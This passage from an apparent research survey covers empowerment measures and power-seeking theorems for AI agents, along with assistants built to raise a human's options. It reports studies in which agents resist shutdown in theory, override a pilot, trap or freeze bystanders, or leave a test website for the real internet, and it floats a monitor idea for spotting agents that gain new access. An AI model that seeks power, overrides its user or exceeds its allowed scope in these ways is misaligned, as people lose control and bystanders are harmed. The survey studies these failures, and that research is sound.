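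The best available reply is *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli. It drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and requires only that a decision-making procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. One example is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. This procedure optimises nothing, but five of the six numbers lead to B. The result does not apply to a procedure that always chooses A, because that procedure is not retargetable. Real training methods may well be retargetable, since developers want methods that can produce systems for many different purposes.

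This reply answers the objection that real systems are not optimal reinforcement learners, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about counting, because the tendency is still a count of parameter settings and developers do not choose settings at random. Thorstad is right that the theorems give no probability that a trained system will seek power, let alone catastrophically. They do show that, in environments with the required structure, only a minority of the possible settings produce a system that accepts shutdown. How often training finds one of those settings when a developer aims for them is an empirical question.

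### From rewards to goals

POWER is easier to interpret when each reward function represents a goal. Suppose each one gives a reward of 1 in a single goal state and 0 everywhere else, and the environment stays in the goal state once it gets there. An agent that arrives after N steps receives a total discounted reward of γ^N/(1 − γ), which the formula's factor of (1 − γ)/γ turns into γ^(N−1). POWER is then the average, over all the goals, of the discounted probability of attaining each one under the best policy for that goal. As γ approaches 1, it becomes the average undiscounted probability.

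In the room with two switches and two lamps, suppose a lit lamp stays lit. If the goal is to light lamp 1, the best action is to press switch 1, which works with probability 0.9. The result for lamp 2 is the same, so the average over the two goals is 0.9.

All three measures were designed for the AI agent, which can preserve its own options while removing a person's. Suppose an assistant locks a resident in a room and keeps the key. The assistant can always unlock the door, so its undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero, although the resident can no longer leave. The same quantities could be calculated for the resident, with the assistant as part of the environment, but the calculation would still be based on the resident acting optimally. Swapping the wiring of the two lamps, which leaves empowerment unchanged, would also leave the average at 0.9, because the best policy is then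 to press the opposite switch, but a resident who trusted the labels would succeed one time in ten.

Turner and colleagues recognised this problem in an appendix. Under some policy the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore defined a second version of POWER using a function, pol, that maps each reward function to the policy the agent would actually follow. One could apply it by giving a real learning algorithm one reward function after another and averaging the results.

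The two versions can rank states differently. In the appendix's example, one state leads to two final states that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards, an optimal agent has more POWER in the second state, ¾ compared with ⅔. An agent that learns by trial and error will in practice find only one of the three final states, so its POWER is ½ there and higher in the first state.

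The resident who has to guess between the switches averages 0.5 under pol, compared with 0.9 under perfect play. Heitzig and Potham later used a model of human behaviour in place of pol in their capability measure.

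## Assistants that raise a human's empowerment, 2017 to 2024

An agent that can calculate its own empowerment can, in principle, calculate another agent's, provided it knows what actions that agent can take and what those actions would lead to. It can then choose its own actions to maximize that agent's empowerment. Such an assistant could help a person without knowing what they want. The usual alternative is *goal inference*, in which the assistant watches the person and works out which goal would explain their behaviour. Goal inference goes wrong when people act in ways the assistant's model does not predict, or when their real goal is not among those the assistant considers.

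Exact empowerment took too much computation to calculate for most of the tasks that researchers tried between 2017 and 2024, so they replaced it with quantities that are easier to estimate. Each replacement also changed which behaviour the assistant was rewarded for.

### Three capacities for three laws

In Isaac Asimov's stories, the Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to keep people from harm, obey their orders and protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, wanted something in the same spirit that a robot could calculate. A rule about "harm" is no use to a machine that does not understand the word, and even lawyers disagree about what it covers. They proposed three channel capacities instead:

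| Quantity | Channel | Law it roughly replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Human's actions to human's sensors | Protect people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human's actions to robot's sensors | Obey people |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors | Protect yourself |

In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far away, its exact position does not affect the person's empowerment, so human empowerment alone gives the robot no reason to come back.

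Transfer empowerment provides that reason. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, and transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot has a clear view, even from a distance. A person could learn to direct such a robot with gestures, although Salge and Polani admit that this is far from giving it verbal orders.

The three quantities can conflict. Suppose a safety mechanism shuts the robot down when a person comes too close. At the edge of the shutdown zone, the person can stop the robot by taking a step, so human-to-robot transfer empowerment rises there while the robot's own empowerment falls. Salge and Polani conclude that control over something shared is a limited resource. They prefer human-to-robot transfer empowerment because the robot-to-human version would give the robot a reason to take control away from the person.

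In a dungeon game by Guckelsberger and co-authors, a computer-controlled companion maximised a weighted sum of several kinds of empowerment, so somebody had to choose the weights. The companion saved itself first, because the player had more health left, and then shot two enemies. Even a measure without goals can depend on a model of how people behave. In another version, the companion avoided standing in front of the player, because its model gave all the player's actions the same probability, including shooting the companion. It kept less distance once the designers had it assume that the player meant well.

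Salge and Polani offered these simulations as proofs of principle, without baselines or human participants, and did not claim a complete account of ethical behaviour. They also recognised that the horizon limits the method. A robot that looks a few steps ahead might stop someone from falling into a pit, but over so few steps an environmental law looks like a pure loss of empowerment, because it restricts what people can do now to prevent damage decades later.

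### Rewarding the spread of outcomes

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (the name stands for Assistance via Empowerment), tested the idea with real people, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. Their assistant learns to maximise

R(s) = R_original(s) + c · E_human(s),

where R_original covers matters that do not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and the weight c sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

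They first compared this assistant with goal inference in a simulated grid. A simulated person walks straight towards a goal, but heavy blocks stand in the way. The assistant can move the blocks and cannot see the goal. To estimate empowerment, it samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of person and blocks that result. The goal-inference assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every step the person takes. The results below are for a person in the centre of the grid with a block on each side, over 100 trials:

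| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps, successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, by counting outcomes | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment, by the faster substitute | 100% | 6.71 |

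Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never corrected the mistake. When the person started in a corner behind two blocks, goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time in every version. Inference is therefore faster than empowerment and just as reliable when the list of goals is short and correct. Empowerment is more useful when the list is long or wrong, although it takes a slower route.

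Du and colleagues needed the faster substitute because the assistant in the next experiment had to learn while a person was playing. They simulated random actions from the current state and used the variance of the final states as the score. This takes little computation, but variance does not separate the effect of an action from the effect of chance. In the room with two switches and two lamps, random presses light each lamp half the time, whether the switches are perfect, right nine times in ten or no better than a coin toss. The variance is therefore the same in all three cases, while empowerment is 1 bit, 0.53 bits and zero, respectively. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes noise is low and equal everywhere.

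The experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player shared the controls with a "copilot" program that was not given the flags' location. The copilot overrode the player only when it estimated that the player's choice was much worse than the best available. Its bonus was the variance of the lander's position over ten random simulations. Because they shared the controls, this bonus reflected the combined abilities of the player and the copilot rather than the player's alone.

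With simulated pilots, the benefit depended on the type of error the pilot made. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts when flying alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot that received the bonus. For a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action, the bonus made almost no difference (37.3% against 38.4%).

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one trained with the bonus, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus had made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with it, at 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.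 Some players said the copilot steadied the craft and left them less control over moving left and right. The study gives good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it gave them more control.

### Counting another agent's choices

AvE needs a simulator in which it can try out actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn from watching alone. Their "altruistic agent" helps a "leader", another program whose policy they had already trained, by maximising the leader's *choice*. They defined choice in three ways:

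- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader might occupy n steps from now under its usual policy.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state n steps from now, which gives less weight to states it will rarely visit.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, and equals entropic choice at n = 1 if every action leads to a different state.

The altruistic agent can estimate the first two from how often it has seen each state follow another. For entropic choice, Franzmeyer and colleagues hold the altruistic agent's actions fixed in the calculation, because otherwise it could raise the score by moving randomly itself.

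Entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and the final state only if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise it also includes entropy due to noise in the environment. A person who presses the two lamp switches equally often has an entropic choice of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits come from the faulty wiring.

The first tests took place in a small grid. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the altruistic agent stood on a switch that held a door open. In the other, the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage, and the altruistic agent only had to keep out of the way. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the agent let the leader reach the apple in both tests. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it blocked the entrance to the passage because the leader would have had fewer choices inside. AvE opened the door only at horizons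 of two to five steps and left the passage clear only at horizons of one or two, so only a two-step horizon worked for both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that AvE's substitute partly measured the assistant's own empowerment.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice in the next two games, because longer horizons took too much computation. In the first, a leader and its partner had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum and its reward 94% with a cooperative partner, compared with 19% and 4% with a random one. An agent trained to maximise the leader's immediate choice helped it about as much as an agent trained on the leader's own reward. For this result, however, the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, which an agent that only watches would first have to estimate.

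The second game was a form of tag in which three altruistic agents protected the leader from pursuers. Training the agents to maximise the leader's immediate choice worked better here than training them on the leader's own reward, probably because immediate choice gave feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it. In a further test, which involved no movement, an agent handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of them. The consumers failed to get what they wanted in 34% of attempts when resources were distributed at random, 8% when the agent was trained on their rewards, and 7% to 8% when it maximised their choice.

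However, immediate choice can give the maximum score both to a leader with many good options and to one with nothing worth doing. The leader in these experiments picks better actions more often, so its next action is hard to predict when several actions are about equally good. This happens when it stands between two apples, but also when it is in an empty room, where every action is equally useless.

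### Learning effective empowerment by contrast

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, took up effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry under the behaviour they actually follow. An assistant can sample that behaviour, whereas the maximum over all possible behaviour would require data that nobody has. Their objective is

average of Σ γ^t · MI(A_t ; S⁺ | s_t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …,

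where A_t is the human's action at step t and S⁺ is a later state, drawn at random so that nearer states are more likely. At γ = 0.9 it lies about ten steps ahead on average. Since the sum runs over the whole future, the assistant has a reason to give up some of the person's influence now for more later.

The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations, estimates this quantity by *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that do not:

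1. Record episodes of the human and the assistant acting together, and pair each moment with a state that came later in the same episode.
2. Train a network that sees the state and both parties' actions to pick out the matching later state from a batch of others.
3. Train a second network to do the same without seeing the human's action.
4. Subtract the second network's score from the first. Up to a constant, the difference estimates log [P(S⁺ | state, both actions) / P(S⁺ | state, assistant's action)], which is large when the human's action made that future much more likely.
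5. Give the assistant this difference as its reward, update its policy, and repeat.

Suppose a resident of the two-lamp room presses each switch half the time. When they press switch 1 and lamp 1 lights, the score is log₂ (0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. When the wrong lamp lights, it is log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, which equals the room's empowerment. A resident who always presses switch 1 scores zero, as before, so an assistant with this objective gets no reward for helping a person whose next action is already certain.

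Myers and colleagues first used the grid with movable blocks from the AvE experiments. With two blocks, their method did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten, it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then turned to Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people played the human's part. One baseline first inferred the human's reward and then maximised it. The average rewards were:

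| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method outperformed the baselines in all three kitchens, but AvE and reward inference were weak baselines. A random assistant outperformed AvE in all three kitchens and reward inference in two. The new method's gain over the random assistant, between 21% and 40%, is more informative. In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to follow the human's lead, as the objective was designed to encourage. It waited until the human had put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full.

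No people took part in these experiments. The method requires the assistant to observe the human's actions, and it assumes that both have the same information about the state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping anyone.

### When effective empowerment implies reward

Myers and colleagues also proved what they believe to be the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. Let E be the effective empowerment defined above, measured with natural logarithms, and let J be the discounted reward that the human obtains on average. Then

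√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where e ≈ 2.718 and β describes how rational the human is. Rearranged, J is at least (e/β) · √E, so a human with high effective empowerment cannot have a very low average reward. The result depends on these assumptions:

- **The human is Boltzmann-rational.** They choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the discounted reward they can expect after that action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best action.
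- **Every pattern of rewards is equally likely.** The human's reward function gives each state a value. After a shift and a rescaling, these values are non-negative and sum to one, and the human's reward function is a uniformly random draw from all the sets of values that fit this description. J is an average over these draws and over starting states.
- **Every state is reachable.** There is some pair of policies for the human and the assistant under which every state has a positive probability of occurring.
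- **The future counts almost as much as the present.** The discount factor γ must be sufficiently close to 1. The theorem does not say how close.
- **The score takes the past into account.** The mutual information at each step is conditional on all earlier states and human actions. This makes no difference if the state already includes the history.

The proof uses the human's hidden reward function. In the long run, where the human ends up depends on what they are pursuing, so their actions cannot reveal more about the distant future than about the reward function. The actions of a Boltzmann-rational human reveal much about the reward function only if some actions are worth clearly more to them than others, which bounds the information by (β/e)² · J².

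The argument depends most on its assumption about rewards, which is that the human is equally likely to care about any state. Real people care about some states more than others. The guest in the cold hotel room, for example, cares far more about the temperature than about which of sixteen coloured lights is on. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other reward distributions, but in general it then needs a correction that gives more weight to the states people are more likely to want. To apply that correction, an assistant would need to know something about people's goals, which the method was meant to avoid.

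Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee may be small. The average reward J lies between 0 and 1. If E = 0.25, the theorem guarantees that J is at least 0.14 when β = 10, but only 0.014 when β = 100. The bound is therefore weakest for the people who pursue their goals most reliably. The theorem also doesn't imply that J rises with E, so an assistant could increase a person's effective empowerment and reduce their reward, as long as the reward stayed above the bound. The proof relies on the third assumption for the step in which the distant future does not depend on where the human is now. That step would fail in an environment where people can die or break things beyond repair.

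### Would empowerment be enough?

In 2022, AI alignment researchers debated online whether it would be enough for a powerful AI system to aim almost entirely at human empowerment. Supporters argued from instrumental convergence that the best plans for very different long-term goals look alike for a long time, so an AI system could help people with the shared part without a detailed model of their values. People's values may also change. A system that locked in today's values, or a mistaken version of them, could do lasting damage, but options would still be useful to people in the future. Lastly, an AI system would need the same prediction skills to seek power for itself as to seek it for people, so a technical obstacle to empowering people would also hinder a power-seeking system.

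Defining empowerment as a maximum over all action sequences can overstate a person's power. Some sequence of keystrokes would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to any given person, so the definition counts that money as already theirs. The solution was to count only the actions that a person could realistically work out. This is sensible, but it requires a model of how the person thinks, and one attraction of the original measure was that it didn't need one.

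Critics also objected that people often want to give up options. A spacecraft hovering above the Moon can reach far more places than one that has landed, so an assistant that maximised the pilot's empowerment might resist landing. Du and colleagues had already seen this in their simulator, where the copilot overrode the player and hovered when they set the weight c too high.

Looking further ahead would solve this problem in some cases, but not all. For example, a real spacecraft that never lands runs out of fuel, which leaves its crew with no options. A longer horizon also solved the problem of the blocked passage in the experiments of Franzmeyer and colleagues. But Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to prevent this, even though the couple may never get those options back. A very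 long horizon also brings back the problem of the Greek gods, for whom no state is better than any other.

Critics also worried that the assistant might make people want more power. It could raise a person's empowerment by persuading them to work more, save more and spend less time with friends. The defence conceded much of this, expecting a capable system to use persuasion early on and perhaps to change people's minds more directly later. But it held that such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, because power helps them get whatever they ultimately want, and that much of what people enjoy, including most video games, is already a form of gaining control. This reply assumes that more power is good for someone who would rather have had something else, which the critics dispute. The defence also admitted that human desires about reproduction depart from empowerment, and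 that a system devoted to a fixed group of people might try to stop them having children.

The most damaging objection is that high empowerment need not help people get what they want, whatever the horizon and even without persuasion. If a machine encrypted everything a person did and used the result to decide the fate of the universe, each action would have a different and enormous effect. The person's empowerment would be vast, but they could not steer towards any outcome they wanted. The later proof that empowerment need not depend on a person's goals formalizes this objection.

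In the defence, the preferred beneficiary was a broad group, such as humanity as a whole, but the assistants of this period mostly served one person or one simulated leader. Myers and colleagues warn that the beneficiary needs to be chosen carefully because power is already unequally distributed, and that anyone could reverse the sign of the objective and use it to weaken a political opponent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) later showed that an assistant that helps one person can disempower a bystander even when nobody intends harm.

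## Tests with code assistants and with several people, 2025 to 2026

Most of the assistants described so far helped a simulated person or program in a grid or a video game. In 2025, researchers applied effective empowerment to programmers working with a coding assistant and to language models browsing the web. Effective empowerment is the information that someone's actions carry under their actual behaviour. Other researchers added a bystander to the grid with the assistant's user. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of any of these studies.

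### Completing the predictable code

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that rests on a wrong assumption, and the programmer who accepts it then has to find and fix the mistake. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to stop before it has to make such assumptions. Their method, Empower, relies on the fact that predictable actions carry little information. A programmer typing routine code has low effective empowerment, because what comes next is easy to guess. If the assistant writes that part, the programmer sooner reaches a point where their choice makes a difference. By the same logic, an assistant in the two-lamp room would press switch 1 for a resident who always presses it.

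The method needs only programs that people have already written, with no record of which suggestions they accepted. It uses a large language model (LLM), which gives a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or a fragment of text:

1. Cut a program at a random place.
2. Let the language model read the text before the cut and calculate the probability of the actual continuation, token by token.
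3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above 2^−η, where the researchers choose the threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write this continuation when it sees the text before the cut.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The total probability is 0.91 after three tokens and 0.55 after four. At η = 0.32 the limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

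Ellis and colleagues justify the threshold with an upper bound on effective empowerment. If X is the programmer's next token, then, given the text so far,

MI(X; future text) = H(X) − H(X | future text) ≤ H(X).

A token with low entropy therefore cannot carry much information about the future. The entropy is unknown, so they estimate it as −log₂ of the probability of the token the programmer wrote. This estimate is correct only on average. If the programmer writes one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits in the first case and 3.32 in the second. For any single token, the estimate can fall below the quantity it is supposed to bound. Errors in the language model matter less, because they can only raise the average estimate.

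The bound also treats every unpredictable choice alike. A programmer who picks one of sixteen equally likely variable names makes a choice with 4 bits of entropy, although the program runs the same way with any of them. The hotel room with sixteen coloured lights had the same problem. The mistake does little harm here, since the programmer only has to type a name, but it means the threshold identifies unpredictable choices rather than important ones.

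### Simulated programmers

In the main tests, language models acted as the programmer. Gemma-3-27B wrote one attempted solution to each of 4,138 problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces, and the assistants learned from all of these attempts, correct or not. Gemma then worked on 554 new problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In each round it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own. Gemma had access to the problem, but the assistant had only the code so far. Ellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer.

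The baselines were untrained versions of the same assistants, some with a cap on the length of suggestions, and versions that had learned to continue the programmer's text for 10, 20 or a random number of tokens. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best baseline reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
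| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, although its two-point lead in the fifth row is about one standard error and could be chance. According to the abstract, Empower improved on a fine-tuned baseline by an average of 192%, but that figure fits only one comparison, in which Llama-3.1-8B reached 28.2% with Empower and 9.7% when trained to write 20 tokens at a time. Over the 20-token baseline, the gains in the six pairings range from 31% to 191%.

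Ellis and colleagues also scored each correct program by the effort it took, as 0.999^(0.1r + 0.5w), where r is the number of suggested tokens the programmer read and w the number they wrote. A correct program that took 500 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores 0.86, and an incorrect one scores zero. Empower also led on this measure, but it did not always have the highest acceptance rate. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the simulated Llama programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from the untrained version with a ten-token cap and 32% from Empower, but solved far more problems with Empower. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that an assistant helps people finish their work.

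These results come close to a measurement of goal attainment. Each problem is a goal hidden from the assistant, the simulated programmer is a model of how someone would pursue it, and the pass rate is the average probability of success. But the simulated programmer could not change code it had already written, so any mistake it accepted stayed in the program. This favours a cautious assistant more than ordinary programming would. Ellis and colleagues also do not report any run in which the programmer worked alone, so although Empower did better than other assistants, these figures cannot show whether it did better than no assistant.

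### Eighteen people at a keyboard

The study with people measured which of two assistants they preferred. Eighteen participants each worked on one of two Python problems, involving either a player on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem alone and then 15 minutes with each assistant, in an order hidden from them and from the researchers. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, one with Empower training and the other without it but with a 20-token cap. A pilot study had suggested that people liked these two versions best.

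| | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were significant, but the difference in relevance was not. The p-value for enjoyment, 0.015, matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.031. Of the 18 participants, 17 said they had to delete less of Empower's code.

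Empower's advantage in acceptance and deletion is less clear in the raw numbers. Because the baseline made so many more suggestions, each person accepted about 21 of them, compared with about 17 from Empower. The baseline's suggestions were also nearly twice as long, which left more to delete. Relative to the average length of a suggestion, people deleted about 22% with Empower and 16% with the baseline, although the suggestions they accepted may have differed in length from the rest. A baseline with equally short and infrequent suggestions would have shown whether people liked where Empower's suggestions stopped or just liked being interrupted less.

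The study does not report how many participants solved the problem, although they could run test cases. The evidence on task success comes from the simulations, which cannot supply this result because they used a different threshold. They used η = 0.32, so the assistant learned only stretches of code to which the language model assigned a probability of at least 80%. The evidence on preference comes from the participants, whose version used η = 4, which admits stretches with a probability as low as 6%.

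People may also prefer an assistant that leaves them with less power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a test with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses. The researchers sampled responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model, a program that learns to predict which response people would favour, to choose among them. It sometimes chose a disempowering response when a harmless one was available. The researchers suggest that people's short-term preferences may favour such responses, and propose training preference models to take empowerment into account. A grader judged whether responses were disempowering, rather than measuring empowerment in bits, and the researchers found that its classifications were sometimes inconsistent. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the preferences of Ellis and colleagues' participants as evidence that they had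 more control.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

A language model that acts on its own makes it easier to test whether effective empowerment predicts success at tasks. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces an estimator for this purpose, called EELMA. It uses the same kind of contrastive learning as the method of Myers and colleagues, but applies it to the agent's own actions. Because the same state can be worded in many ways, EELMA first converts each text into a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

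Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two games small enough for direct calculation. When they rewrote the descriptions of a grid in varied prose, a method that counts states treated each wording as a new state, and its average estimate fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011. EELMA's average was 0.155 bits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, EELMA did much worse with varied prose, averaging 0.025 bits when the directly calculated value was 0.295. Elsewhere they report a typical error of 0.127 bits for EELMA in the reworded puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

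Song and colleagues then tested four language models on WebArena, a set of copies of real websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They compared the estimates with discounted reward, which is higher for tasks that the agent finishes quickly. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 for three of the four kinds of site, but each figure is based on only four models. There was no relationship on the shopping site, and they suggest that the bottleneck was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, still higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited.

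Estimated empowerment is less closely related to actual success than to discounted reward. On the copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 5%, yet their estimated empowerment was about the same, at 0.39 and 0.42 bits. GPT-4o had a much higher estimate, 0.71 bits, but completed 14%, less than o3.

High estimates could also reflect influence that was useless for the task. Qwen2.5-32B left the copy of Reddit for outside websites, including the real Reddit, in about 40% of its attempts. The many pages it could reach there raised its estimate but didn't help with the task. In a customer-service test with three sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models had higher estimates and higher rewards on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where no model succeeded more than 7% of the time, the order of the estimates reversed. The smaller models invented invalid commands, each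 of which produced a different error message, so their actions had a large and predictable effect on what they saw next.

The estimator was better at locating moments when an agent gained access to something. In one test, GPT-4o had to find a hidden page of login details before it could use an administrator's panel, and it succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid username or password scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative even though true mutual information cannot. The difference was clear for passwords but not significant for usernames. A monitor based on such scores might detect an AI system acquiring new powers that nobody had listed in advance.

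These results all concern the agent's own empowerment, and none of them measures a person's power. They support using effective empowerment as a rough indicator of an agent's competence when it can already do some of the tasks. The failures would matter just as much for a person, because someone who got a new error message with every click would also have a high score.

### A bystander in the grid

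An assistant can affect people other than its user. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, considered caregiving, where an assistant may aim to support someone's general autonomy rather than help with one task. In the fuller study, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, they and Claire Jie Zhang placed a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal, get a reward of 1 when they arrive, and then receive a new goal. The assistant learns to help the user, and its objective does not include the bystander.

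The bystander's loss is the difference between two scores:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over a run, looking three steps ahead from each state. The reference assistant acts at random. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. A penalty based on reachability could miss such a loss, because a state can remain reachable through other people's actions after the bystander's own actions have stopped mattering.

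In practice, Yang and colleagues used a simpler estimate. Their program tries each of the bystander's possible first moves, simulates the remaining steps many times with everyone, including the assistant, moving at random, and calculates how much knowing the first move helps predict where the bystander ends up. The score therefore depends on where the assistant has put the boxes and itself, but not on what it would do next. If an assistant would close a gap whenever the bystander came near, the score would not fall until the assistant had closed it.

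They compared two objectives. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment. The other, which they call goal inference, helped the user towards a specific goal, and according to an appendix it could observe that goal. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander, with 100 generated layouts per row:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
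| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that maximised empowerment thus harmed the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts. Results for the two objectives did not differ significantly in the first two rows but differed strongly in the last two. The layouts were the same, so the differences must come from what the assistants had learned to do. Yang and colleagues think the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander as interference and removed it by freezing the bystander for three steps. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

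In the layouts with the greatest losses, assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push but not pull boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another narrowed a passage with boxes and stayed in it. An assistant that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander brought no benefit.

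Yang and colleagues also proved a condition under which such harm must occur. Suppose some of the assistant's actions raise the user's empowerment but each lower the bystander's by at least δ bits in the long run. If the trained assistant takes η more of these actions than the reference assistant (counted with discounting), and everything else that changes gives the bystander less than ηδ bits, the bystander ends up worse off. For example, if ten extra actions each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits, the bystander loses unless the other changes add at least 2 bits. The proof is mainly a matter of adding up gains and losses, and the hard part is finding out how large those other gains are.

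The percentages do not carry over to other settings. The published procedure for generating layouts starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap them and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path, so the user needs help in these layouts. The definition also counts any loss, however small. If Yang and colleagues classified the layouts this way, rates near 50% could come from an assistant that helps the bystander as often as it harms them. That explanation is much less plausible for the 96% rate of the goal-directed assistant with the power to freeze.

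### Adding the bystander to the objective

Yang and colleagues tried only one remedy, which was to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than in the other grids. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest.

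Reward in these grids counts the goals that each person reaches, so this experiment also gives some direct evidence on goal attainment. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander reached significantly more goals under the joint objective and the user significantly fewer. The bystander's empowerment and goal attainment moved in the same direction. But both people were simulated by path-planning programs whose goals were particular cells in a small grid, where reaching a goal depends mostly on being able to move freely.

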